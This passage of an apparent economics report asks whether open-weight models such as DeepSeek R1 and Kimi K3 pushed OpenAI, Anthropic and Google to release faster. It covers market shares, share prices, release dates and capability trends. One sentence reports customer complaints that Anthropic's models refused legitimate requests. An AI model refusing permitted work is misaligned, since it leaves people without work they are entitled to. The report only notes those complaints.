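The formula's estimate of the loss is only 8% higher than the accounting's, even though the accounting doesn't use the sensitivity or frontier growth. The formula also predicts well how fast versions lose share on average across twelve uses, including for models released after the period used to estimate the sensitivity. It is less accurate for individual uses. Versions lose share about 1.4 times as fast as predicted in programming and about 0.6 times as fast in role-play.

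### How much of the pressure comes from open weights

The figure of 0.53 is the rate at which each closed developer would lose share to an open alternative if that alternative kept up with the frontier while every closed developer stopped improving its models. Zhang and colleagues assign the open alternative 19% of the market, so it accounts for about a fifth of the total competitive pressure.

They then consider what would happen if open models got closer to the frontier. Between early 2024 and spring 2026, the gap between the best open model and the best model overall shrank from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations. They calculate that a narrowing of this size would raise the open option's share from 19% to 39% and its pressure to 1.09, about two fifths of the total. But the 19% comes from the end of the period, after the gap had already narrowed, so the 39% describes the effect of a second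 narrowing of the same size, which had not happened. The measured share of the "open-weight option" fell as the gap narrowed, averaging 27% up to May 2025 and 15% afterwards.

This odd result probably reflects what the category contains. In the theory, the category is an open model sold at running cost, but in the data it is everything left over: free versions of models, small models without benchmark results, and variants made by hobbyists. Well-known open models such as DeepSeek V3 count as ordinary rivals, and open-weight models make up 55% of the weekly observations of paid versions. When a paid DeepSeek model takes customers from Claude, the loss counts under "newer rival versions". So 0.53 is not an estimate of the pressure from open weights, and the four fifths taken by rivals include both open and closed models. Zhang and colleagues do not report the split between the two.

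In the formula, each group of rivals exerts pressure in proportion to its share, so usage data can give a rough range for the part due to open-weight models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), with data up to April 2026, finds that these models had about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but only about 15% of the money spent there. They would therefore account for roughly half of the pressure measured by tokens, or a seventh measured by spending. Both figures assume that an open model draws customers evenly from all other models. If open models mostly do simple, cheap work, they take less from the leaders than their token share suggests.

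Even an exact split would not show what would have happened without open models. If they disappeared and the market shrank by half, a typical frontier version's share would double to 3.2%, but its obsolescence rate would fall only from 2.78 to 2.73. Closed rivals would make it obsolete almost as quickly, provided that they improved at the same pace. If competition from open models speeds up closed developers, however, those rivals would improve more slowly without it. The formula can't test this because it takes the pace of improvement as given.

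### Why developers might take turns in the lead

In the earlier logit example, a better open model first raised the reward for an upgrade and then lowered it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that, with prices held fixed, this turn comes at a market share of 68%. Below that share, a stronger rival reduces the value of a small improvement. No version on OpenRouter has reached that level; the highest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had 47% of tokens. By this calculation, the lost-profit effect outweighs the escape effect for small improvements.

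Large improvements can still be worthwhile. Suppose three equally good developers each have 27% of the market. One that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, about three and a half months of frontier progress, gains 19 points and reaches 46%. One that falls the same distance behind loses 13 points and drops to 14%. Because the gain is larger than the loss, a developer whose rivals are keeping pace would rather jump ahead, or fall back and save the money, than match them. In one of the paper's simulations, a firm 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, because its share is so low that a small improvement wins few customers.

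Zhang and colleagues also simulate release timing with two developers. Each month, a developer can pay a fixed cost to release a frontier model or keep selling its old one. If both released in the same month, both would pay and neither would gain a lead. Each does better to wait until the other's model has aged a little, so the lead alternates between them. When a release costs 0.4% to 0.8% of the market's annual revenue, each developer releases four to six times a year. If the two maximised their joint profit as a cartel, they would release three or four times. Competition between closed developers therefore makes releases more frequent in this simulation.

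Zhang and colleagues do not estimate whether a better open model makes developers release sooner, either in the simulation or in the data. In the simulation, the frontier advances at a fixed speed whatever the two developers do, and the open alternative follows at a fixed distance.

They do show that a developer has little time to earn back its costs. Over its lifetime, the median closed version earns about five times its monthly revenue as measured four weeks after launch. If a training run costs $100 million to $1 billion and the developer keeps 60% of revenue after running costs, the model has to reach annualised revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month to pay for that run. A developer can spread the cost by building several versions on the same base model, and it can use what it has learned when it builds the next model.

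### Closed models lost share while their use grew

Token counts show a large shift towards open models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compares three weeks of OpenRouter traffic. The closed models in the table are from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | The four developers' closed models, trillion tokens | Their share |
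|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers' share fell by almost two thirds while their volume grew nearly fortyfold. DeepSeek released R1 in the first of these weeks, but the four developers' share had hardly changed a year later. Almost all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, when their volume still nearly tripled. Open models were therefore taking most of the new use, while total use of closed models kept growing. Without cheap models, some of the new work might have gone to closed models, and some would have been too expensive to do.

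Other counts of OpenRouter's traffic show the same shift. According to *State of AI* (2026), open-weight models reached about a third of tokens by late 2025. By June 2026, they accounted for 69% of tokens from the models that the investor Tunguz could classify. According to Mozilla, DeepSeek overtook Google in weekly requests in August, after Google had led for 51 weeks.

Revenue has shifted to open models less than usage has. The economists Nagle and Yue found that in 2025 closed models had about 80% of usage on OpenRouter and 96% of revenue, as Nagle reports in the Linux Foundation's *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era*. Customers therefore paid about six times as much per token for closed models as for open ones. MIT Sloan adds that open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance at release, and that customers worldwide could have saved about $25 billion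 a year by choosing the better-value model. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that open models cost 90% less than closed ones of the same measured intelligence, an even larger price gap.

Switching costs explain part of the premium. Taboga notes that a company using a coding agent such as Claude Code has to set up permissions, connect it to other software and write prompts that suit the model, then redo some of this if it switches. Customers also take time to move after they have decided to. Zhang and colleagues estimate that half of the eventual change in a model's share happens within five and a half weeks. Large customers can recover the cost of moving sooner because they save on more tokens. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

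Closed models may also be better in ways that the benchmarks miss, as their lead on private tests suggests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* describes companies that use cheap models for routine coding and summaries, and save expensive ones for their hardest problems. On OpenRouter, however, only 36% of applications used more than one model in the latest month covered by *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*. Most of the others would have to replace their only model to benefit from a cheaper one, so they probably switch less often but move more of their usage when they do.

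### Buyers outside OpenRouter

OpenRouter leaves out most of the market. It does not cover consumer apps such as ChatGPT, or large companies that negotiate contracts directly with a developer. It also excludes open models that customers run themselves or buy directly from a host. OpenRouter handled about 23 trillion tokens a day in October 2026, just over half as many as the host Fireworks handled.

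OpenRouter's customers can also switch models unusually easily. Zhang and colleagues expect large companies to replace their models more slowly, because they have to test each new one in their own systems. They expect models in consumer apps to lose traffic at least as fast as on OpenRouter, because the developer usually makes its newest model the default, which moves users off the old model without losing them to another company.

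Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900% as of 30 September 2026, meaning that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after accounting for those who left. About 11,900 customers who had each spent at least $100,000 over the year supplied 74% of revenue. Open models became the majority on OpenRouter during the same year, so that shift did not reflect a general departure of Anthropic's large customers.

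The analyst Patience (2026) reports in *Edition 15* that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 147% in the second quarter to 45% in the third, when revenue reached $16.8 billion. Moonshot released Kimi K3 early in the third quarter, so open models may have contributed to the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, instead blames dissatisfaction with several of Anthropic's recent models, problems with data retention and the strength of OpenAI's closed model Astra. Neither explanation is based on data about where customers went.

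Profits do not yet show a collapse either. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion, but Patience attributes most of it to how the company accounts for its financing. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter. It might have been higher without open rivals, and one profitable quarter is weak evidence about the next few years.

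Patience argues that open models can limit what closed developers charge even without winning many of their customers. Price data give this only modest support so far. Zhang and colleagues compared the prices of 172 models before and after DeepSeek's releases of early 2025. The quarter priced furthest above DeepSeek V3 became 9% cheaper on average, while the quarter priced lowest relative to it became 5% more expensive. Developers could respond by setting lower prices for new models, which this comparison of existing models would miss. But Claude Fable 5 cost about eleven times as much as GLM-5.2, so any limit on prices at the top of the market was weak.

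The pressure on margins is easier to see among the makers of open models. Zhang and colleagues compared these companies' prices with those of the cheapest outside host of the same weights, treating the host's price as a rough measure of running cost. The implied margin was 10% for DeepSeek and 19% for Moonshot, but 83% for Alibaba. *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens* (2026) notes that open releases may stop, especially if their makers get closer to the frontier.

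In a Mozilla survey of software developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both, which suggests that many buyers treat the two as complements. Open models were 12 percentage points less likely to be used in a finished product or service. Developers who had stopped using open models mostly complained about the work of running them, while cost mattered about equally to those who stopped and those who stayed. Better hosting could therefore win open models more customers even if they stayed as far behind in capability.

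## What did the leading developers do after DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3?

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Both open-weight releases coincided with sharp falls in technology shares. If open models push frontier developers to move faster, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should have shown some sign of speeding up after these releases.

### What was new about each model

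R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. It roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on tests of mathematics and science, and scored 139.7 to o1's 142.7 on Epoch AI's capability index. It was also surprisingly cheap. Taboga records that DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the cost of training R1's base model at $5.6 million, against an outside estimate of $79 million for GPT-4. DeepSeek's figure left out earlier research and trial runs, and later analyses cast doubt on it.

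Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought people were overreacting to R1. He told the newsletter ChinaTalk that the cost of a given level of capability had already been falling about fourfold a year, and that R1 fit that trend. He thought the news was that a Chinese company had achieved the expected drop in cost.

K3 was surprising for its size. It had 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks it below Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch AI also scored K3 lower, at 157.3, compared with 162.5 for Fable 5 and 161.1 for Sol.

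K3 was also not especially cheap. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of Sol, but K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model on Artificial Analysis's tests. Running all the tests cost $2,437 with K3, $3,443 with Sol and $712 with the open model GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) noted on launch day that K3 was not cheap by Chinese standards.

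R1 is therefore the better test of how frontier developers respond to a cheap rival, while K3 mostly tests how they respond to one more strong rival at close to the usual price. For its first eleven days, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot, as with a closed model. Moonshot published the weights, a 1.56-terabyte file (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), on 27 July, a date it had announced in advance.

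### How share prices moved

Taboga compares prices at the start and end of a short window around each event. The window for R1 starts four days after the release, because investors reacted late.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| SOX index of chip makers | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
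| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not listed | −17.1% |

The broad market fell by almost the same amount after R1 and K3, but different companies took the largest losses. Taboga interprets R1 as a sign that AI might need fewer chips, and K3 as evidence of another credible supplier of strong models. Before K3, Zhipu had the highest-scoring open model. Futures linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, which were not yet listed, fell by only 1.8% and 5.0%. On that evidence, investors thought K3 threatened other Chinese laboratories much more than the frontier developers.

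Taboga warns that these are not causal estimates. Both windows were during earnings seasons, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Other news could also have hidden part of the models' effect, so that effect could have been larger than the falls. The futures traded thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges, so their prices are less informative than ordinary share prices. Share prices also reflect investors' expectations, which may have differed from the developers' own.

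### OpenAI's promise after R1

On 27 January 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called R1 impressive and wrote, "We will pull up some releases." Few frontier developers have said so plainly that an open-weight model changed their schedule. But in the fuller version of the message, quoted in Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better*, he added that OpenAI was mostly excited to "continue to execute on our research roadmap", so he was promising earlier releases but no change to the research plan.

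Even the releases may not have come earlier. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January, eleven days after R1, but Altman had said on 20 December, when OpenAI announced the o3 models, that o3-mini would come out around the end of January. BGR's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Responds To DeepSeek Hype* guessed at the time that he meant the o3 model that OpenAI had already unveiled. Altman had said in December that the full o3 would follow shortly after o3-mini, but it came out only on 16 April. OpenAI may have brought forward smaller launches, but Altman did not name the ones he had in mind.

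OpenAI's prices moved in both directions. It charged $4.40 per million output tokens for o3-mini, 63% less than for o1-mini but twice the price of R1. Four weeks later it launched GPT-4.5 at $150. In June it cut the price of o3 from $40 to $8. Competition from cheap open-weight reasoning models or from Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already selling for $10, could explain that cut equally well.

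In his interview, Amodei spoke more directly about speed. He said that the United States would need "some amount of acceleration" to stay ahead of China, and that this would leave less time to be careful. But he was talking about competition from China, not from open models. He called the availability of the weights mostly "a red herring" and said that a model's strength accounted for 80% to 90% of how much it mattered as a competitor. Amodei sells closed models and was arguing for controls on chip exports, so he had reasons to say this. Even so, his account seriously weakens R1 as evidence about open weights, because a closed DeepSeek model of the same strength and price might have had nearly the same effect on Anthropic.

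### Capital spending after R1

Developers expanded their building plans after R1. They would have cut them if R1 had persuaded them that they needed fewer chips. Microsoft had already said on 3 January that it would spend $80 billion on data centres that financial year. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre plan, the day after R1 came out. On 24 January, Meta announced capital spending of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025. In early February, Alphabet announced $75 billion and Amazon about $100 billion.

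Companies take months to settle budgets of this size, so the early figures mostly reflect decisions they made before R1. Later increases are more informative. Meta raised its range to $64–72 billion in April, and Alphabet raised its figure to $85 billion in July, citing demand for cloud services. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, according to Taboga, who thinks cheaper AI led people to use much more of it.

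Axios' *Altman calls DeepSeek's R1 "impressive" and promises better models* (2025) quotes Altman as saying in January 2025 that computing power was "more important now than ever". Liu's *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (2026) reports that analysts also expected demand for computing power to keep rising after K3.

So R1 did not reduce spending, which counts against the simplest version of the lost-profit effect. It is much harder to show that R1 increased spending, because demand was growing quickly for other reasons, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon earn money from open models too. More data centres also don't necessarily mean more research, because many of the chips are used to serve customers.

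### The fast releases after K3

Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash five days after K3, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 three days after that. Taboga describes these releases as competitive responses. Opus 5 ranked first on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, where K3 had ranked third at launch.

Anthropic had clearly trained Opus 5 before K3 appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety and capability report released with the model, gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and describes extensive use of Opus 5 in Anthropic's own research before release, as well as tests by AISI. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* quotes many companies that had early access and had compared the model with its predecessors on their own work. Very little of this could have happened in the eight days between the two releases.

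K3 could still have changed Opus 5's release date, but the timing is in line with Anthropic's earlier releases. Opus 4.7 came 70 days after Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 came 42 days after that, an average gap of 56 days. Opus 5 followed 57 days later. The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* counts it as Anthropic's fourth model in under two months, so the company was releasing models quickly well before K3.

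Anthropic had another reason to want a strong new model on sale. The US government had withdrawn its Fable and Mythos models a month before K3 came out, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). A company that has just lost its best products may hurry the next one whatever its rivals do.

Neither Opus 5 nor Gemini 3.6 Flash advanced the frontier on Epoch AI's index. Opus 5 scored 161.6, slightly below Fable 5, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 154.1, slightly below Gemini 3.1 Pro. These differences are well within the margin of error, but neither model was a large improvement. Anthropic presented Opus 5 as a model that comes close to Fable 5 at half the price. Opus 5 was better than Opus 4.8 and cost the same, $25 per million output tokens, which was still two thirds more than K3.

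### What a release within days can show

A company can change a launch date or a price within a week, but not the research behind a model. If K3 led Anthropic to start a research project in July 2026, the results might not reach customers until 2027.

The leading developers release models so often that dates alone can't show even a change in timing. The table lists their main releases around the two events, with scores on Epoch AI's index in brackets, and leaves out minor updates and most small models. For K3, the last row covers only the first two weeks, when a quick reaction would have appeared.

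| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months before R1 | o1-preview, 12 Sep (135.8); o1, 17 Dec (142.7) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet update, 22 Oct (134.3) | Gemini 1.5 Pro update, 24 Sep (132.7); Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 Dec (135.2) |
| Six months after R1 | o3-mini, 31 Jan (141.5); GPT-4.5, 27 Feb (137.6); o3, 16 Apr (147.1) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb (141.8); Claude Opus 4, 22 May (143.0) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb (135.6); Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31 Mar (144.6) |
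| Six months before K3 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb (156.2); GPT-5.4, 5 Mar (156.5); GPT-5.5, 23 Apr (158.7); GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul (161.1) | Opus 4.6, 5 Feb (155.0); Opus 4.7, 16 Apr (155.9); Opus 4.8, 28 May (157.7); Fable 5, 9 Jun (162.5) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb (154.6); Gemini 3.5 Flash, 19 May (154.4) |
| Two weeks after K3 | none | Opus 5, 24 Jul (161.6) | Gemini 3.6 Flash, 21 Jul (154.1) |

The table has five releases before R1 and seven after it, but which releases to include is partly a matter of judgment. A stricter count, of every release on Epoch AI's list that raised a company's own best score, gives six in the six months before R1 and seven in the six months after, which is no real change.

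In the six months before K3, the three companies made ten main releases on nine different dates. For a day chosen at random from that period, there was a 39% chance that one of those releases came within the next eight days. The release of Opus 5 eight days after K3 is therefore weak evidence that K3 prompted it.

The order of releases can also suggest the opposite, that closed models prompt open-weight releases. K3 came seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol, and in May 2025 DeepSeek released an improved R1 six days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Özcan and colleagues describe that update as bringing R1 back within close range of the best closed models. DeepSeek almost certainly didn't train it in six days, so the timing doesn't show that it was built in response to Opus 4. The same caution should apply to Anthropic's releases that closely follow open-weight ones.

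### Did capability grow faster?

A lasting effect on research should eventually make capability grow faster. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the acceleration began in April 2024. On either estimate, progress sped up before DeepSeek released R1.

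Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests this more carefully by fitting eight kinds of curve to each of four measures of capability and checking how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures, a pair of straight lines fit best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. The paper found no acceleration on the fourth, which gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. A new training method explains this pattern better than pressure from a competitor.

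The scores show no sign that R1 made the trend steeper after January 2025. The best score rose by 12.7 points in the six months before R1 and by 4.8 in the six months after. This comparison is a little unfair to the later period, because the earlier one includes the one-off jump to reasoning models and GPT-5 came out 18 days after the later one ended. With GPT-5 included, the best score rose by 7.3 points in the first seven months after R1, which is about what the trend predicts.

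This evidence is weaker than it may appear. Only two of the models on the new, steeper line came out before R1, so a modest change in slope at that point would be very hard to detect. A steady line is also compatible with a real effect, because progress might have slowed in 2025 without DeepSeek. But the index does fairly clearly rule out a large jump in speed after R1.

It is too early to tell for K3. The best score had risen by 7.4 points in the previous six months, in line with the trend. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Opus 5 was above the older trend line, but the company did not see this as a change in slope beyond the one it had already noticed with Mythos Preview, a model that came before K3.

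According to the website Globaia, METR judged in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled. But METR was examining how much AI had sped up the company's AI research, not how the company responded to competitors, and its estimate included unreleased models. Three months is also a short time for a decision made after K3 to have such a large effect.

### Models held in reserve

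Some commentators think that American laboratories keep a stock of finished models and release one whenever a competitor catches up. Taboga says that no public evidence confirms this. If it is true, a strong open model could lead these laboratories to release new capabilities sooner without any change in their research.

Developers certainly have unreleased models. OpenAI showed o3 about four months before customers could use it. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not made Mythos 5 publicly available and instead sold Fable 5, a scaled-down version that posed less of a cybersecurity risk. But a model is a strategic reserve only if the company could sell it now and chooses to hold it back until a rival pressures it to release, so a model waiting for tests or safeguards does not qualify.

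Holding such a model back would be expensive. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances 3.5 points in three months, which is most of the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. A model held back for three months loses much of its advantage before it earns any revenue, and a rival developer may release a better closed model in the meantime. Frontier models also lose market share so fast that the first weeks after release matter a great deal.

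Developers also have reasons to delay a release. A new model takes some customers from the developer's existing models, and it may need chips that are already in use. Competitors can start distilling it once it is on sale. A short delay that the company can end at any time is therefore more plausible than a large stockpile of unreleased models.

If Anthropic had been holding Opus 5 back and released it because of K3, its next release should have taken longer, unless research had also sped up. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, only 39 days after Opus 5. But this doesn't settle whether K3 prompted the release of Opus 5, because Anthropic develops several sizes of model at once. Internal schedules from before 16 July would settle it, because they would show when Anthropic had planned to release Opus 5.

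### Competing on something other than capability

A developer that cannot charge much for being slightly ahead may look for other ways to keep its customers, such as publishing open models itself. Eleven days after R1 came out, Altman wrote in a Reddit Q&A that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, but that changing this was not the company's top priority. OpenAI announced an open-weight model in March 2025 and released gpt-oss-120b in August. The model scored 140.7 on Epoch AI's index, about one point more than R1 had scored in January.

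OpenAI's policy change is a clearer response to open models than any of the closed releases, because its chief executive explained the reason for it within days of R1. Taboga also counts Google's Gemma and Nvidia's Nemotron as part of the American response. But both companies had released models under those names in February 2024, eleven months before R1, so DeepSeek can at most have encouraged them to continue.

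The same problem affects the list of responses to K3. Axios describes American companies "scrambling to fight back" that week, but Thinking Machines released its open model on 15 July, the day before K3, and SpaceXAI published Grok Build, the software behind its coding agent, rather than a model. A larger group of releases came in early October, when several Western companies published open models within about a week, according to *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear* (Capelouto, 2026).

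Meta, unusually, released both a closed and an open model that month. Muse Wonder was its first closed model at the frontier. Three days later, Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers. Patience observes that Meta makes no money directly from either model and has no cloud business to sell the closed one through. He thinks the open model will be good enough for many of the customers Muse Wonder needs. Releasing a free competitor to its own best model makes sense only if Meta expects to profit elsewhere.

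Developers can also keep customers by selling more than a model. Taboga argues that customers buy a service, and the weights are only part of it. The service also includes software that gives the model tools and recovers from its mistakes, access to current information, enough chips to answer quickly, and a contract with someone who is liable if things go wrong, none of which comes with published weights. Within days of launching K3, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it didn't have enough chips to serve them.

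Developers can also offer a range of models, so that a competitor that matches one of them does not win over all their customers. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in three sizes a week before K3 appeared. The smallest, Luna, scored 156.2, about the same as K3.

Taboga compares all this with the spread of open-source software from the 1990s. Microsoft, for example, was once hostile to Linux, a free operating system, but later sold it as part of its cloud service. He believes free alternatives pushed closed developers to innovate and make their products more distinctive. The history suggests that closed companies can survive a free competitor, but it is less useful for judging speed, because he does not measure how fast they would have innovated without one. Open-weight models also come mostly from companies that pay for expensive training runs, not from volunteers.

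Frontier developers have so far shown little sign of moving into products or open releases instead of racing on capability. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b two days before GPT-5, and Meta reached the frontier in the same week that it published its strongest open model. These companies can afford to do both because a model well behind the frontier is usually much cheaper to train. This could change if products and contracts become better at keeping customers than a lead in capability is, because a developer would then lose less by releasing its next model a few months later.

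## Do other pressures explain the pace better?

Frontier developers would have reasons to hurry even if nobody published model weights. They compete with one another, they need investors' money, their governments want to stay ahead of other states, and AI now does part of their research. The claim that open-weight models speed up developers therefore needs evidence that these models add to the other pressures.

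Two questions help to tell the pressures apart. The first is whether the frontier was already advancing quickly before strong open models existed. If it was, open models did not start the race, although they could still be keeping it going. The second is whether a pressure would remain if every Chinese model were closed but just as capable. If it would, the pressure comes from having a strong competitor rather than from open weights.

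### Closed rivals

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released its closed model Gemini 3, Sam Altman sent OpenAI's staff a memo declaring a "code red". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), he wanted faster responses, better reliability and more personalisation. A week later, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said publicly that the code red would force the company to focus (Nolan, *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, 2025).

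The code red was a clearer reaction than anything OpenAI is known to have done after R1 or K3. It delayed products that could have earned money, whereas Altman's promise after R1 to bring releases forward did not change the research plan.

It is less clear that the code red made the frontier advance faster. OpenAI put off other work, including agents, to improve things like response speed in one product, and agents are arguably closer to frontier research. Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Altman's memo also promised a new reasoning model the following week, and that this model had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests. Gemini 3's release could have changed the new model's launch date but could hardly have changed the research behind it, as with Opus 5 after K3.

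Google had declared its own code red three years earlier, after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in 2025 that in a different world Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway. Google released its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. By Pichai's account, even this code red may have barely changed Google's launch date.

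By 2026 OpenAI's closest rival was Anthropic. In early September, while OpenAI was presenting its new model Astra, Anthropic released updated versions of Fable and Mythos. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes the updates as responses to complaints about cost, data sharing and the refusal of legitimate requests. Anthropic was trying to please customers who could easily have switched to OpenAI. Some could also have switched to an open model, so the updates may have been a response to competition from both.

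### Investors

Developers must commit money to chips and data centres long before the resulting models earn anything. In June 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* described the two companies' plans to go public as a contest for computing power, in which the first to list would gain an advantage in chips, data centres and talent. Anthropic filed confidentially on 1 June and publicly on 26 October, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

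OpenAI and Anthropic both needed to show growth. Goldman notes that in December 2025 OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and had to increase its subscription revenue to satisfy investors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $47 billion in May, while reports suggested that OpenAI's finances were weaker. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter 2026 rate, so Anthropic has to grow a great deal to pay for what it has ordered.

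But pursuing growth doesn't necessarily mean advancing capability. In *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the consultancy Forrester expects Anthropic to put cost efficiency ahead of capability in its coding product in the near term. Public shareholders also have limited power to make the company hurry. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its founders' company holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial interest generally elects the majority of the board. Anthropic also isn't short of cash for now, with $131 billion on hand by Mowshowitz's count.

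The prospectus is weak evidence about open-weight competition. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) lists the prospectus's risk factors concerning China. One is that stricter Western regulation could let companies in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster. Another is that companies that distill Anthropic's models could sell similar products more cheaply. Neither risk depends on whether the competitor publishes its weights. Companies also list almost every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the inclusion of a risk is little evidence that it drives their decisions.

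Investors can pass on pressure from open models as well as create their own. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that an early investor in Anthropic said companies were waking up to how much they spent on Claude, and that this was a risk worth monitoring. Investors who worry about cheap substitutes may press a developer to stay ahead of them, so investor pressure can't be fully separated from open-weight competition.

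### Rivalry with China

In *2028* (2026), Anthropic calls it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It predicts that if Chinese laboratories are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models faster and with less safety work. This prediction does not involve open weights, which the paper discusses separately as a misuse problem because people can remove the safeguards from a model once its weights are published.

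Anthropic was arguing for tighter chip controls, so it had an interest in presenting the race as close. Still, its reasoning is consistent with Amodei's comment after R1's release that the published weights were mostly a distraction.

American officials and policy analysts give openness a larger role. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues in *Two Loops* (2026) that open models give China another path to AI leadership, because wide use helps their makers improve them and better models attract more users. Brookings describes a race over who uses AI and how, in which low prices and free downloads help Chinese models even though they generally trail the best American ones. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of betting on frontier models could be losing ground to this cheaper alternative.

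However, a government that fears losing users abroad does not necessarily need faster frontier research. It could subsidise exports or encourage American companies to publish their own open models. Frontier research is the obvious response to the other fear, that China will build the most capable model first. That fear would be just as reasonable if the model were closed.

National rivalry may motivate developers and officials, but the US government has also acted on concerns other than speed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the leading developer's best models. Anthropic suspended all customer access to them until the department lifted the restrictions.

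### AI that speeds up AI research

The pace can also rise without any change in competition. If AI writes code, runs experiments and finds mistakes, the same researchers with the same motives get more done. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that models could hardly program four years earlier but now produce most of the code at the leading AI companies. In November 2026, METR judged that this kind of effect had about doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic.

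The effect should be strongest at the frontier, because the developer with the best model can use it to help build the next one. Anthropic expects frontier models to help build their own successors. If so, open models may fall further behind, and they would put less pressure on frontier developers just as those developers sped up.

Cheaper research also changes how a developer responds to a close follower. In the earlier example of release timing, each model cost $3 billion and earned a premium of $1 billion a month, so the developer did best to stop once open models needed only two months to catch up. If AI halves the cost to $1.5 billion, the developer can release a new model every two months and still make $0.5 billion on each, so the same open model now speeds up the frontier instead of stopping it.

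Competition may be one reason why developers automate research so quickly. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. But those rivals include OpenAI and Google, so this is not evidence about open-weight models in particular.

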